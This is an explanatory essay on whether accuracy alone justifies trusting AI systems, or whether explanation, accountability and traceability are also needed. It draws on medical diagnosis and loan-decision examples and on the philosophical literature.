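# Predictive accuracy and accountability as grounds for trusting AI systems

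## What the disagreement is about, and the terms it uses

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read medical scans, score loan applicants and advise parole boards, often without being able to follow how a system reached its result. Philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and regulators disagree about what would justify trusting such a system. Some hold that a well-tested record of accuracy is enough. Others also want reasons for the result, a person or organisation accountable for it, or records that trace it to its causes and makers. Several proposals try to combine these demands into one score or rule.

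Suppose a hospital must choose between two systems for diagnosing disease from scans. System O is right in 95% of test cases. It outputs only a diagnosis, keeps no record of which version produced it, and comes from a maker that disclaims responsibility for errors. System T is right in 88% of test cases. It lists the findings behind each diagnosis and logs every result, and a named company has agreed to take responsibility for its errors. A patient who wants only a correct diagnosis has an obvious reason to prefer System O, but one who has just been misdiagnosed has an equally obvious reason to wish the hospital had bought System T.

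### Properties that come apart

The two systems differ in several ways at once, and arguments about trust often run the differences together.

| Term | Meaning | System O | System T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | The share of outputs that turn out correct on a stated set of cases | 95% | 88% |
| Reliability | The tendency to give correct results across the conditions of actual use | Unknown | Unknown |
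| Opacity | Users cannot follow why the system gave one output rather than another | Yes | Less, if the listed findings really drove the output |
| Explanation | An account of why the system gave this output, or of why someone made a decision | None | With each diagnosis |
| Transparency | Openness about data, purpose, performance or inner workings | Test score only | Test score, reasons and logs; the rest unknown |
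| Accountability | A relation in which a party must explain and justify its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences | Maker refuses it | A named company accepts it |
| Traceability | The possibility of following a result back, through records, to the inputs, version, design choices and people that produced it | None | At least in part |

Neither test score is enough to decide the second row. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks developers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and it uses "reliability" only for performance over a period of time under given conditions. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that is accurate at first but not reliable. It correctly diagnoses more serious cancers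 among patients from a postal district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory shuts down and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates cancers there as more serious than they are, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. T's 88% could likewise be the better score if it holds in every ward while O's 95% holds only on the scans its maker picked.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) adopt an existing list of three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, users' lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. Publishing the code would remove the first cause but not the third. If O's maker released its code, training data and test results, O would become fairly transparent, but a radiologist still could not tell why it had marked a particular shadow as a tumour.

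An explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a system that classifies a mole as melanoma and reports that the mole is asymmetrical and wider than 6 millimetres. The doctor then knows what the classification was based on, but not whether it is correct.

Traceability covers more than a log of what the machine did. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends it to how a system was built and for what purpose, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. T's log might show which version of the software analysed a scan, when it did so and which doctor signed off, without showing why the software classified the scan as malignant.

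Records do not guarantee traceability either. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software pipeline that approved a release based on fourteen evidence records, all of which left the tested system's identity blank, so they could not show what had been tested. Azarang also distinguishes tracing a step from justifying it, which means showing that the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit the step. For example, a hospital could trace every step of a reckless diagnosis and still be unable to justify it.

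### Who answers, to whom, and for what

Unlike the other properties, accountability is a relation between people and organisations. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or body that can ask questions, pass judgement and attach consequences. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, break the relation down further and apply it to a bank that uses AI to grant loans. The bank answers for its credit-assessment algorithm to a customer who complains that the data were discriminatory. The customer asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised. Getting the decision revised this way is also an example of contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and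 have it reconsidered.

The description of System T includes only one part of this scheme, the responsible party, which is the person or organisation that must answer for a system's result. It omits whether the company answers to the patient or only to the hospital that paid for the software, what standard will be used to judge a missed tumour, and whether the company would then owe compensation or only an apology.

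These blanks matter in practice. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites a finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable at all to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders have the first relation in mind and its critics the second, so they are not arguing about the same thing. The same dispute would arise over a company that satisfies its client but ignores the client's patients.

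On Johnson's account, the disclaimer from O's maker does not necessarily free it from accountability. An actor can defy a demand for an explanation and still be accountable, and repeated demands can help to create an obligation that people did not previously recognise. The hospital could also be accountable, even though the system is opaque. Johnson cites a principle of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, that institutions should answer for the decisions of algorithms they use "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how those algorithms work.

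It could even be accountable without being at fault. A person can have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did, as Lechterman points out, and a hospital that compensated every patient O misdiagnosed would be doing this whether or not it ever found the cause. The reverse case is a complete set of logs that nobody has a duty to read. (Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap where a system causes harm and there is nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible.)

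Johnson says that software cannot itself be accountable, because an algorithm cannot have obligations, respond to questioning or face consequences, and directs attention to designers and users instead. Some philosophers whom Lechterman discusses disagree, arguing that people can sanction a system by modifying or deleting it. That is a weaker sense of accountability, since deleting O would give a misdiagnosed patient neither a justification nor redress.

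### Reliance and trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* recounts how the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. People who rely on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it fails, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. Reliance is acting on a thing's output, or planning around it, whatever one thinks of the thing. Trust adds a further attitude, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Proposals include an expectation of goodwill and an expectation that the other party will honour a commitment. A minority of philosophers hold "risk-assessment" views, which do not distinguish trust from reliance in this way. On these views, to trust someone is just to judge that relying on them carries little risk.

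This dispute is about whether "trusting an AI system" makes sense. Durán and Pozzi report that one camp calls it a category mistake, because software has no goodwill and cannot bear an obligation, while another camp loosens the conditions for trust so that software can meet them. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock argue that accounts of trustworthy AI tend either to restrict trustworthiness to full agents, which rules AI out, or to reduce it to reliability, which makes the word redundant. They instead treat the system as part of an institution and require three features: competence at the task, responsiveness to the morally important facts of the setting, and public evidence of both. By that standard, O's accuracy is relevant only to competence.

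Researchers who run experiments use the words more loosely. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), in studies of people working with AI, trust usually means a user's subjective attitude towards a system, and reliance means accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and notes that people may take AI advice despite reservations about its source. "Trustworthiness" is also ambiguous. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) find it used both for a property of a system and for a user's impression of one. A survey showing that doctors trust T more than O would therefore not establish which system deserves their trust.

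A hospital wants appropriate reliance, which means doctors follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. If O's test score held, a doctor who accepted all of O's outputs would be right 95% of the time but would catch none of its errors.

### Believing an output and letting it decide

Suppose O reports that a patient has cancer. Whether it is rational to believe the report is an epistemic question, one about grounds for belief. Answering it does not settle the moral question of whether it is right to let the report determine what happens to the patient.

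Durán and Jongsma accept this even though they defend opaque systems. They argue for computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief in its results even when nobody can see how it works, but they add that such belief is necessary but not sufficient for acting. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups would say they were putting safety first, and a correct assessment of the risk would not be enough to decide between the two courses.

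Durán and Pozzi discuss a starker case, a neural network that classifies people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of 95%, the same as System O's. A judge who sent someone to prison because of the curve of their nose would violate due process, even if the network were more accurate.

The two questions are not always easy to separate. Véliz and colleagues observe that a diagnostic algorithm may contain a judgement about what counts as a healthy body, and that a system recommending chemotherapy may contain one about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the system is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find that judgement and question it.

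Still, keeping the questions apart resolves some disagreements. Véliz and colleagues, replying to Durán and Jongsma, grant at least for the sake of argument that reliable black boxes can justify belief, and much of their worry concerns consent and patient autonomy. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Similarly, an engineer who calls O more trustworthy because it makes fewer errors and a lawyer who prefers T because someone will answer for it could both be right.

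Evaluators can also seem to disagree when they are checking different things. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) separates three things an evaluator might check: whether users follow a system when it is correct, whether the system meets set criteria such as accuracy and fairness, and whether a particular user has good grounds for relying on a particular output. A doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis because the screen looks authoritative is following the system when it is correct, but without good grounds for relying on that diagnosis.

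Some of the disagreement remains after this sorting, because people also differ over what it takes to believe an output rationally. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) includes both demonstrated reliability and openness about a system's limits among the conditions for deferring to it, and counts opaque training data as a possible reason to withhold belief. NIST says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but that it is hard to establish whether an opaque one is, especially as it changes over time. System O's 95% figure, for example, applies to the version the testers ran. Since O keeps no record of its version, the hospital cannot confirm that the same one is now reading its scans, which weakens the case for O's accuracy as well.

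There are five competing views on what a hospital in this position should require. The first is that a reliable record is enough, so O would deserve reliance if its accuracy held up in use. The second is that those who make a decision owe reasons to the people it affects, even when the decision is correct. The third is that someone must answer for the result and face consequences if it was wrong. The fourth is that the result must be traceable through records to its causes and its makers. The fifth is that the criteria should be combined, either in a trust score, which merges several measures into a single number, or in a rule that sets a minimum for each criterion.

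## The view that a reliable record is enough

If both test scores held up in use, a hospital that diagnosed 10,000 patients with System T would misdiagnose about 1,200 of them, compared with 500 with System O. People who think a reliable record is enough doubt that many patients would accept those 700 extra errors in exchange for T's explanations and logs.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

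The best-known argument for this view comes from medicine. The argument is that doctors should judge machine learning models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, and that they already accept interventions whose workings nobody understands. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes this as an argument from consistency, attributes it to the philosopher Alex John London, among others, and then criticises it.

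London begins with the opposing intuition, that a real expert can say why a recommendation is right. This is true in some fields. A structural engineer can explain why an arch will bear a given load, because engineers know most of the relevant causes and can quantify them. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Their own judgement is often opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the clinical trials, a doctor adjusts the treatment from experience, and a colleague cannot inspect the associations behind the adjustment.

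Relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the treated group developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

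London concludes that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, a careful test of whether something works deserves more weight than an explanation of why it should work. A less accurate model leaves more diseases undetected and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. Anyone who prefers such a model therefore has to show that it benefits patients in some way that makes up for these errors.

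The mastectomy case is a weaker guide to AI than the lithium case, because the surgeons were misled by a theory about cancer, whereas a doctor who asks why System O called a scan malignant wants to know how the system reached that result. London replies that knowledge about a system can mislead too. If a model treats a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient will return to hospital, a doctor who learns this may mistake the association for a cause and act on it, though nobody has tested whether that would help.

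London would approve AI systems roughly as regulators approve drugs, for named uses only. Developers would have to test a system on several data sets, compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it as medical practice changes. A high score like System O's 95% would qualify a system for such a trial, but not for routine patient care.

### The pneumonia model

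Both sides cite a neural network that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which predicted how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who needed a bed, it might have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. Caruana's team therefore preferred a less accurate model whose users could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

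London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the care patients normally received, which was what its data allowed it to predict. Its predictions were wrong only if taken to show who would die without that care. If the data had recorded each patient's treatment in detail, even a simple model would have learned that asthmatics who miss intensive care are in danger. London therefore recommends validating a system for the exact decision it will inform and forbidding other uses.

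This account of the mistake seems right, but it doesn't explain how anyone would catch it. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, since the asthmatics among them would also have survived more often. A trial of the kind London recommends could have exposed the problem, though perhaps only after some asthmatics had gone without intensive care. A safer method would be to feed the network pairs of patient records that differed only in whether the patient had asthma, and compare the scores. This can be done without seeing inside the network, but only if somebody thinks to check asthma.

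### Justified belief without an explanation

London's argument concerns medical practice, but it fits a general theory of knowledge called process reliabilism, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this theory, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate it with a standard example. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both see a pink-spotted flycatcher, and both identify it correctly. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified. The expert does not have to be able to describe the mental process behind the belief or prove that the process is reliable.

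Smart and colleagues think most people who use machine learning have already adopted this view without noticing. They accept it as an account of when to believe a model's output, but they want human procedures around the model when a decision also needs a moral justification.

The computational reliabilism that Durán and Jongsma defend builds on *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), which adapted process reliabilism to computer simulations. A simulation can run through far more steps than any person could check, so scientists could hardly ever justify believing its results if they had to check every step. Durán and Formanek instead name four grounds outside the program: verification and validation of the software, tests of whether results hold when the model's assumptions change, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

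In carrying this over to medical AI, Durán and Jongsma quote a formal version of the claim. Let T mean that a system's next set of results is trustworthy. Then

P(T | a reliable process produces the results) > P(T | an unreliable process produced the earlier results by luck).

A good record matters because it is a sign that the system tends to get things right. A system could have the same record by luck, but then there would be no reason to expect the luck to continue.

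They also argue that explanations cannot replace a reliable record as grounds for trust. Suppose a second program reports that System O called a shadow malignant because of its ragged edge. The doctor needs a reason to believe the second program. If that program is also opaque, the doctor needs a third program to explain it, and so on. A doctor who stops this regress by relying on the second program's good record could have relied on O's record in the first place. The argument is effective against explanations added to an opaque system from outside, but it does not apply to models simple enough for people to read directly.

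Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about whether computational reliabilism requires transparency. They say it does not, but later in the same paper call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), the newest statement of the theory, justification no longer depends on showing how the algorithm works internally.

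### More than a test score

In Durán's 2025 version of this view, only a reliable algorithm can justify belief in its output, and an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. "True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand.

Most of the work is gathering evidence that an algorithm meets this standard. Durán calls these pieces of evidence reliability indicators and compares them with the grounds for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics, the user's skill and a scientific community able to dispute what the user claims to see.

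| Kind of indicator | What it covers | A question for System O's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy and error rates, handling of data, validation, tolerance of new conditions, past results of similar methods | Does the 95% hold on images from other scanners? |
| Computer-based scientific practice | The expert knowledge and established theory that developers build into the system | Did radiologists help to decide what the system counts as disease? |
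| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by scientists and others | Have outside researchers reproduced the result? |

The network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals shows why Durán thinks the first row is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built it using about 1,850 identity photographs. The 95% reported for it is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen photograph from one group above a randomly chosen one from the other, not the share of photographs it classifies correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. This suggests the original network had picked up a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

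Durán grants that the network sorted the photographs well, but denies that this justified believing anyone was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with research on either. Durán adds that developers can manufacture a high score by choosing the data and settings. He also cites Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they moved.

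London regards a lack of theory as normal in medicine, whereas Durán thinks that data analysis cut off from wider scientific knowledge is unlikely to deserve scientific credentials, however accurate it is. But Durán allows an exception when the relevant scientists go on to test the outputs themselves, which brings the two views closer. Lithium would qualify for this exception, since clinical evidence supports it even though theory does not yet explain it.

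Durán's main example of the third row is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses and endanger patients with already weak immune systems. The team that proposed it largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. The argument between the two groups helped to settle which patients the recommendation suited, which no accuracy score had done. Durán reads the pneumonia network in a similar way. It was statistically accurate, but doctors had assumed that it compared patients receiving the same care, and nobody had worked out with them whether this was true.

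A hospital would still find this theory hard to apply. Durán does not say how much each indicator should count or what to do when they conflict, so two careful buyers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence about System O.

### What people want interpretability for

Another argument for the view is directed at its opponents' demand for interpretability. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. Krishnan adds that people who ask for interpretability usually want it as a means to some other goal, and that it would be better to pursue that goal directly.

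One such aim is justification. Pedeferri's summary of *Against Interpretability* (2021) quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who, asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Even a true description would not show that the answer was right, and neither would a list of the connections that became active inside System O. Another aim is non-discrimination. To find out whether a loan system treats women worse than men, a regulator can compare its decisions on applicants who are otherwise alike. The third is reconciling conflicting human and machine judgements. A radiologist who disagrees with System O could check which of them was right more often when they disagreed about similar scans in the past.

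Krishnan admits that this is not a decisive case for giving up the concept. The argument also depends on which aims people have. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, agree that transparency is not what matters most, but they propose replacing it with an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. A good record gives a patient reason to think that a diagnosis is probably correct, but no understanding of why. If that understanding is one of people's aims, looking past interpretability to its purposes will not lead them to System O.

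Robbins, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, goes further and argues that requiring explanations would make AI redundant. An explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that person could have programmed them into an ordinary automated system. Robbins overlooks how much easier it is to recognise a bad reason than to list all the good ones. A radiologist who cannot write down complete rules for finding tumours would still object on learning that a system had relied on a label printed at the edge of the image.

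### Certifying how a system behaves

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, proposes a way to make a record specific enough for a user to assess. The user first writes a trust contract stating the tasks, the kind of cases and what counts as success. The user then collects behaviour certificates, each pairing a piece of evidence with a conclusion about how the model will behave. For example, if a model classifies a training image correctly but misclassifies a rotated copy, the certificate would pair that result with the conclusion that the model will probably misclassify other rotated images.

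Shen expresses trustworthiness as a probability, P(S = 1 | B), where S = 1 means that the model fulfils the contract and B is the set of available certificates. The probability is subjective and applies to one contract at a time, so a model could score highly on a contract about accuracy and badly on one about fairness.

Certificates vary in quality, so Shen suggests grading each from 1 to 5 on how well its conclusion follows from its evidence, how relevant it is to the contract and how easily people can understand it. The best evidence usually comes from running the model on the cases the contract covers. Examining a model's internal workings can also provide a certificate. When analysts found that one image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, they could predict that it would fail on pictures of spoons without sauce.

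Still, Shen argues that people can evaluate trust in a model without seeing inside it. They may be unaware that the model exists, know of it but have limited use of it, be able to run it whenever they like, or be able to run it and also understand its workings. Being able to run it at will is sufficient for evaluating trust, because they can then test it against any contract. On many real problems, running the model is also necessary, for the same reason that engineers test complicated software even when they can read all the code.

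The claim that a reliable record is enough holds only for contracts that people can express as something a computer can measure. Shen concedes that ethical principles are hard to express this way and that thorough testing can take enormous effort, but would rather see people work on these problems than fall back on interpretability. Access is also a problem. A hospital may be allowed to send System O only a limited number of scans through its maker's website, and the patient may not know that the system exists, so both would depend on certificates that someone else produced.

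### Who checks the record

Process reliabilism does not require the believer to show that a process is reliable. That makes sense for the expert bird-watcher, but someone choosing a guide from two strangers who both claim to be experts needs evidence. The hospital is in the same position as the person choosing a guide. Even if System O is reliable, the hospital cannot choose it for that reason without some way of finding out.

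Developers hold much of the evidence. Several of Durán's indicators concern how people specified, coded and maintained the algorithm, which nobody can determine from the outputs. Durán acknowledges that documentation is often incomplete and that even full documentation would miss informal practices and small disagreements among developers. Such unwritten competence is especially hard for outsiders to verify. Shen notes a similar imbalance, in which developers and users may judge the same model differently because they have seen different certificates.

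Records of failure also matter. Durán's example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses of radiation. The machine had cryptic error messages and no backup mechanism to keep a software fault from becoming a catastrophe. Later programmers could learn from the case only because people worked out what had gone wrong and wrote it down.

Defenders of the view can reply that someone independent should do the checking. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) want AI regulation to centre on validation, with tests before and after deployment, third-party auditors and publicly funded test data. They would also require developers to document their data sources, their methods and the system's limitations. A reliabilist can accept all of this, because the records would be used to show that the tests were sound and would not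 have to explain any particular diagnosis. But System O keeps no record of its version, so it could not meet even this demand. The view therefore requires some record-keeping in the form that its defenders can support.

### Which patients the record covers

A record covers only certain cases, and a process that is reliable for those may fail on others. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by following polarised light. Oil polarises light more strongly than water, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. Shen describes a similar mistake in early medical AI, when people tested a model on patients at one hospital and concluded it would work at another.

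Durán accepts that algorithms may be reliable only locally and cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This shows that the American results were a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, though it does not prove that the system was wrong, since the doctors could have been mistaken.

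The same problem arises within a single hospital. System O could be right for about 97% of one group of 9,500 patients and only 60% of another group of 500, and still score 95% overall. A patient in the smaller group might be better off with System T. The hospital could measure accuracy in narrower groups, but each would contain fewer test cases, and results from a dozen patients who closely resemble that patient would be weak evidence of how accurate the system is for them.

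Grote thinks the comparison with drugs fails here because findings about a model's performance do not transfer to new settings the way findings from drug trials do. A different camera, labelling method or mix of patients can make a model malfunction, and opacity makes it harder to foresee which changes will matter. For example, some models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays had relied on text in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote still grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings.

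London, Durán and Shen would all respond that a hospital should use a system only where someone has tested it, and should conclude no more than the evidence supports. This narrower claim answers the objection, but it means a hospital cannot rely solely on the record from the maker's test site and will need new evidence whenever its scanners or patients change.

A system's record also depends on what the testers measure. London regards a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models as a prejudice that leads to deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a preference for accurate black boxes over less accurate but interpretable systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice", because patients benefit only if they and their doctors respond well to a system's output. London could accept this without abandoning the view, because he has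 already asked for trials that measure what happens to patients. If patients lived longer when their doctors used System T, T would have the better record.

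## The view that people affected are owed reasons

Suppose instead that patients lived longer when their doctors used System O. Anyone who judges a system by its record would then choose O. Some philosophers would still object, because they think people who make important decisions owe reasons to those affected, even if giving reasons doesn't improve any result. Most of them have banks, employers and government offices in mind more than hospitals.

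### A refused loan

Rosa asks her bank for a loan to train as an electrician. The bank refuses and tells her only that the model behind the decision is 95% accurate.

Rosa, whose loan application was rejected by the bank's model, cannot tell from the model's overall accuracy how often its rejections are wrong. Suppose the bank tested the model on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 900 had repaid and 100 had defaulted. The model caught 80 of the defaulters but also rejected 30 people who had repaid, so it made 50 mistakes and was 95% accurate. Approving everybody would have been 90% accurate. Of the model's 110 rejections, 30, or 27%, were wrong. A different model could also be 95% accurate by catching only 52 defaulters and rejecting 2 people who had repaid, and then fewer than 4% of its rejections would be wrong. Both calculations cover only people who received loans, because the bank never finds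 out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

Rosa can use the figure to compare the bank with any other lender that publishes one measured the same way. She cannot use it to check whether the bank had her income right, decide what to change before reapplying, or argue that the bank's rule is unfair.

Suppose the bank adds that it refuses people whose debt repayments exceed 40% of their income, because such borrowers have defaulted much more often. Rosa earns £2,000 a month, and the bank's records show repayments of £900, or 45%. But £300 of this is for a car loan that she finished paying off last month. Her repayments are actually 30% of her income, so she has grounds for an appeal. If the £900 had been correct, she would have known to reduce her repayments to £800 before applying again.

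### Planning ahead and contesting afterwards

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) compares him with teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of scores from a secret, complicated model, and who could find nobody to explain the scores.

Vredenburgh says that people in this position lack "informed self-advocacy", a set of abilities for looking after one's interests within an institution. People need to be able to influence its rules, plan around them, and get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected.

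The argument for a right to explanation has three premises. The first is that self-advocacy matters a great deal when people cannot realistically avoid an institution, such as a court, a welfare office, or a private firm that controls something they can hardly do without. Power over people who cannot opt out is legitimate and fair only if they can follow the rules and correct errors. The second premise is that opacity threatens self-advocacy and that explanations protect it better than other information would. The third is that nobody could reasonably refuse the burden of providing explanations.

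Vredenburgh supports the claim about other information with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have filed one, because they would not know why the employer thought the score was relevant or whether it was a good measure of anything.

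On this account, people have a right mainly to an explanation of the rule. The decision-maker must state the rule, give the main reasons for it, and say what people can generally do to satisfy it, but need not describe the motives behind a single decision.

Knowing the general rule a system follows can be enough to show that an individual decision is wrong. The Australian government used an automated system to detect welfare overpayments. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and claimed benefits for the next six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they earned nothing. After campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without learning how the system had processed their own files.

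Many people would need help to use an explanation like this, so Vredenburgh would also give them free access to experts. Welfare applicants in Indiana could once ring a caseworker and ask which document was missing. When the state tried automating the process, they had nobody to ring about notices that mentioned a "failure to cooperate".

The account is less convincing for models that follow no short rule. Engineers can build a simpler model that imitates a complex one and offer the simpler model's rules as the explanation. If the imitation agreed with the bank's model nine times out of ten, the published rules would predict the wrong result for about one applicant in ten. Rosa might reduce her repayments to the stated level, apply again and still be refused. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only abstract and partly inaccurate explanations. She would rule out a high-stakes system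 that distributes harms or entitlements if people had no opportunity to learn how to comply. A more abstract explanation may be enough when a system distributes other benefits.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that there is no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. They accept that explanations are sometimes important, but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. If so, Vredenburgh's premises about necessity and burden would often fail, even if self-advocacy matters as much as Vredenburgh says.

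### Explanations for the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that decision-makers owe explanations first to the whole political community and only then to people like Rosa.

Lazar argues that officials and companies exercise power over people when they use automated systems to govern them, for example when an agency allocates welfare or a platform decides which posts to remove. This power is in tension with people's liberty, with equality between citizens and with collective self-government, even when the results are good. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to act. Lazar adds that citizens must be able to check whether both conditions are met, which they cannot do if nobody can explain how the decisions are made.

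To show why citizens must be able to find out who has authority over them, Lazar imagines a town that has a computer secretly appoint 100 litter constables at random and keep no record of them. If one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter, the resident cannot tell a real constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give the constables authority.

This argument mostly requires explanations of decision systems. If asked, those who govern should be able to show which rules a system applied, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised its use. They should put this in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they do not have to explain every decision as they make it or describe the mathematics of a neural network.

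Lazar also replies to London's comparison with medicines that work for unknown reasons, arguing that if results were all that mattered, nobody would have grounds to overthrow a wise and kind dictator. Medicine is also a special case, because trials can show whether a treatment works and doctors usually want what is good for their patients. A judge who detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest will never learn what the defendant would have done if released. Rosa's bank is in a similar position with the people it refuses, and its interests differ from theirs.

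However, the argument gives Rosa a weaker claim to reasons than it gives the public. Lazar says that if a decision is justified in substance, the person it affects will often have no valid complaint, even when the process was illegitimate. In those cases, it is everyone else who can complain. It is also harder to argue that a bank governs its customers than that a welfare agency governs the people it serves, especially if the bank's customers can borrow elsewhere.

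### Autonomy and respect for patients

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, discusses algorithms that do not explain their outcomes, building on a causal account of opacity. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, summarises Vaassen's argument as the claim that people need explanations to keep shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. The argument depends on the assumptions that autonomy includes this ability and that people cannot use it well without knowing what causes the decisions that change their lives.

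This argument requires an explanation of the particular outcome. General advice about loans would not be enough if Rosa had been refused for a reason it didn't cover. Knowing the reason could help her even if she could not change it. For example, if the model had marked her down for her age, she could stop rearranging her finances and try another lender.

Chan (2023), whose work Buijsman also discusses, similarly argues that doctors must treat patients effectively and with respect for their dignity and autonomy, and that they cannot do this unless they can explain a diagnosis or recommendation. A doctor who can say only that System O reported cancer would not meet this requirement, even if O was right. But the doctor needs to explain only the medical decision. If a biopsy confirmed the cancer, the doctor could explain the diagnosis from the biopsy without mentioning O.

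| Argument | Who has a claim to the explanation | What the explanation is about |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh: self-advocacy | People subject to an institution they cannot avoid | The rule, the reasons for it and how people can generally satisfy it |
| Lazar: legitimate power | The political community first, then the people affected | The decision system, including who authorised it |
| Vaassen: autonomy | People whose lives the decision changes | The outcome and its causes |
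| Chan: respect for patients | The patient | The diagnosis or recommendation |

### A defence that depends on outcomes

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also defend explanation, but on different grounds, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They argue that doctors may refuse to use systems they do not understand, so patients would not benefit from those systems' extra accuracy. Designers would then have a reason to build interpretable systems even if the doctors' refusal were mere prejudice.

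They add that doctors do not always need the most accurate system. In an interview study they cite, some medical practitioners wanted software only to flag suspicious areas of an image for them to judge themselves. For that purpose, knowing why the software flagged an area could matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

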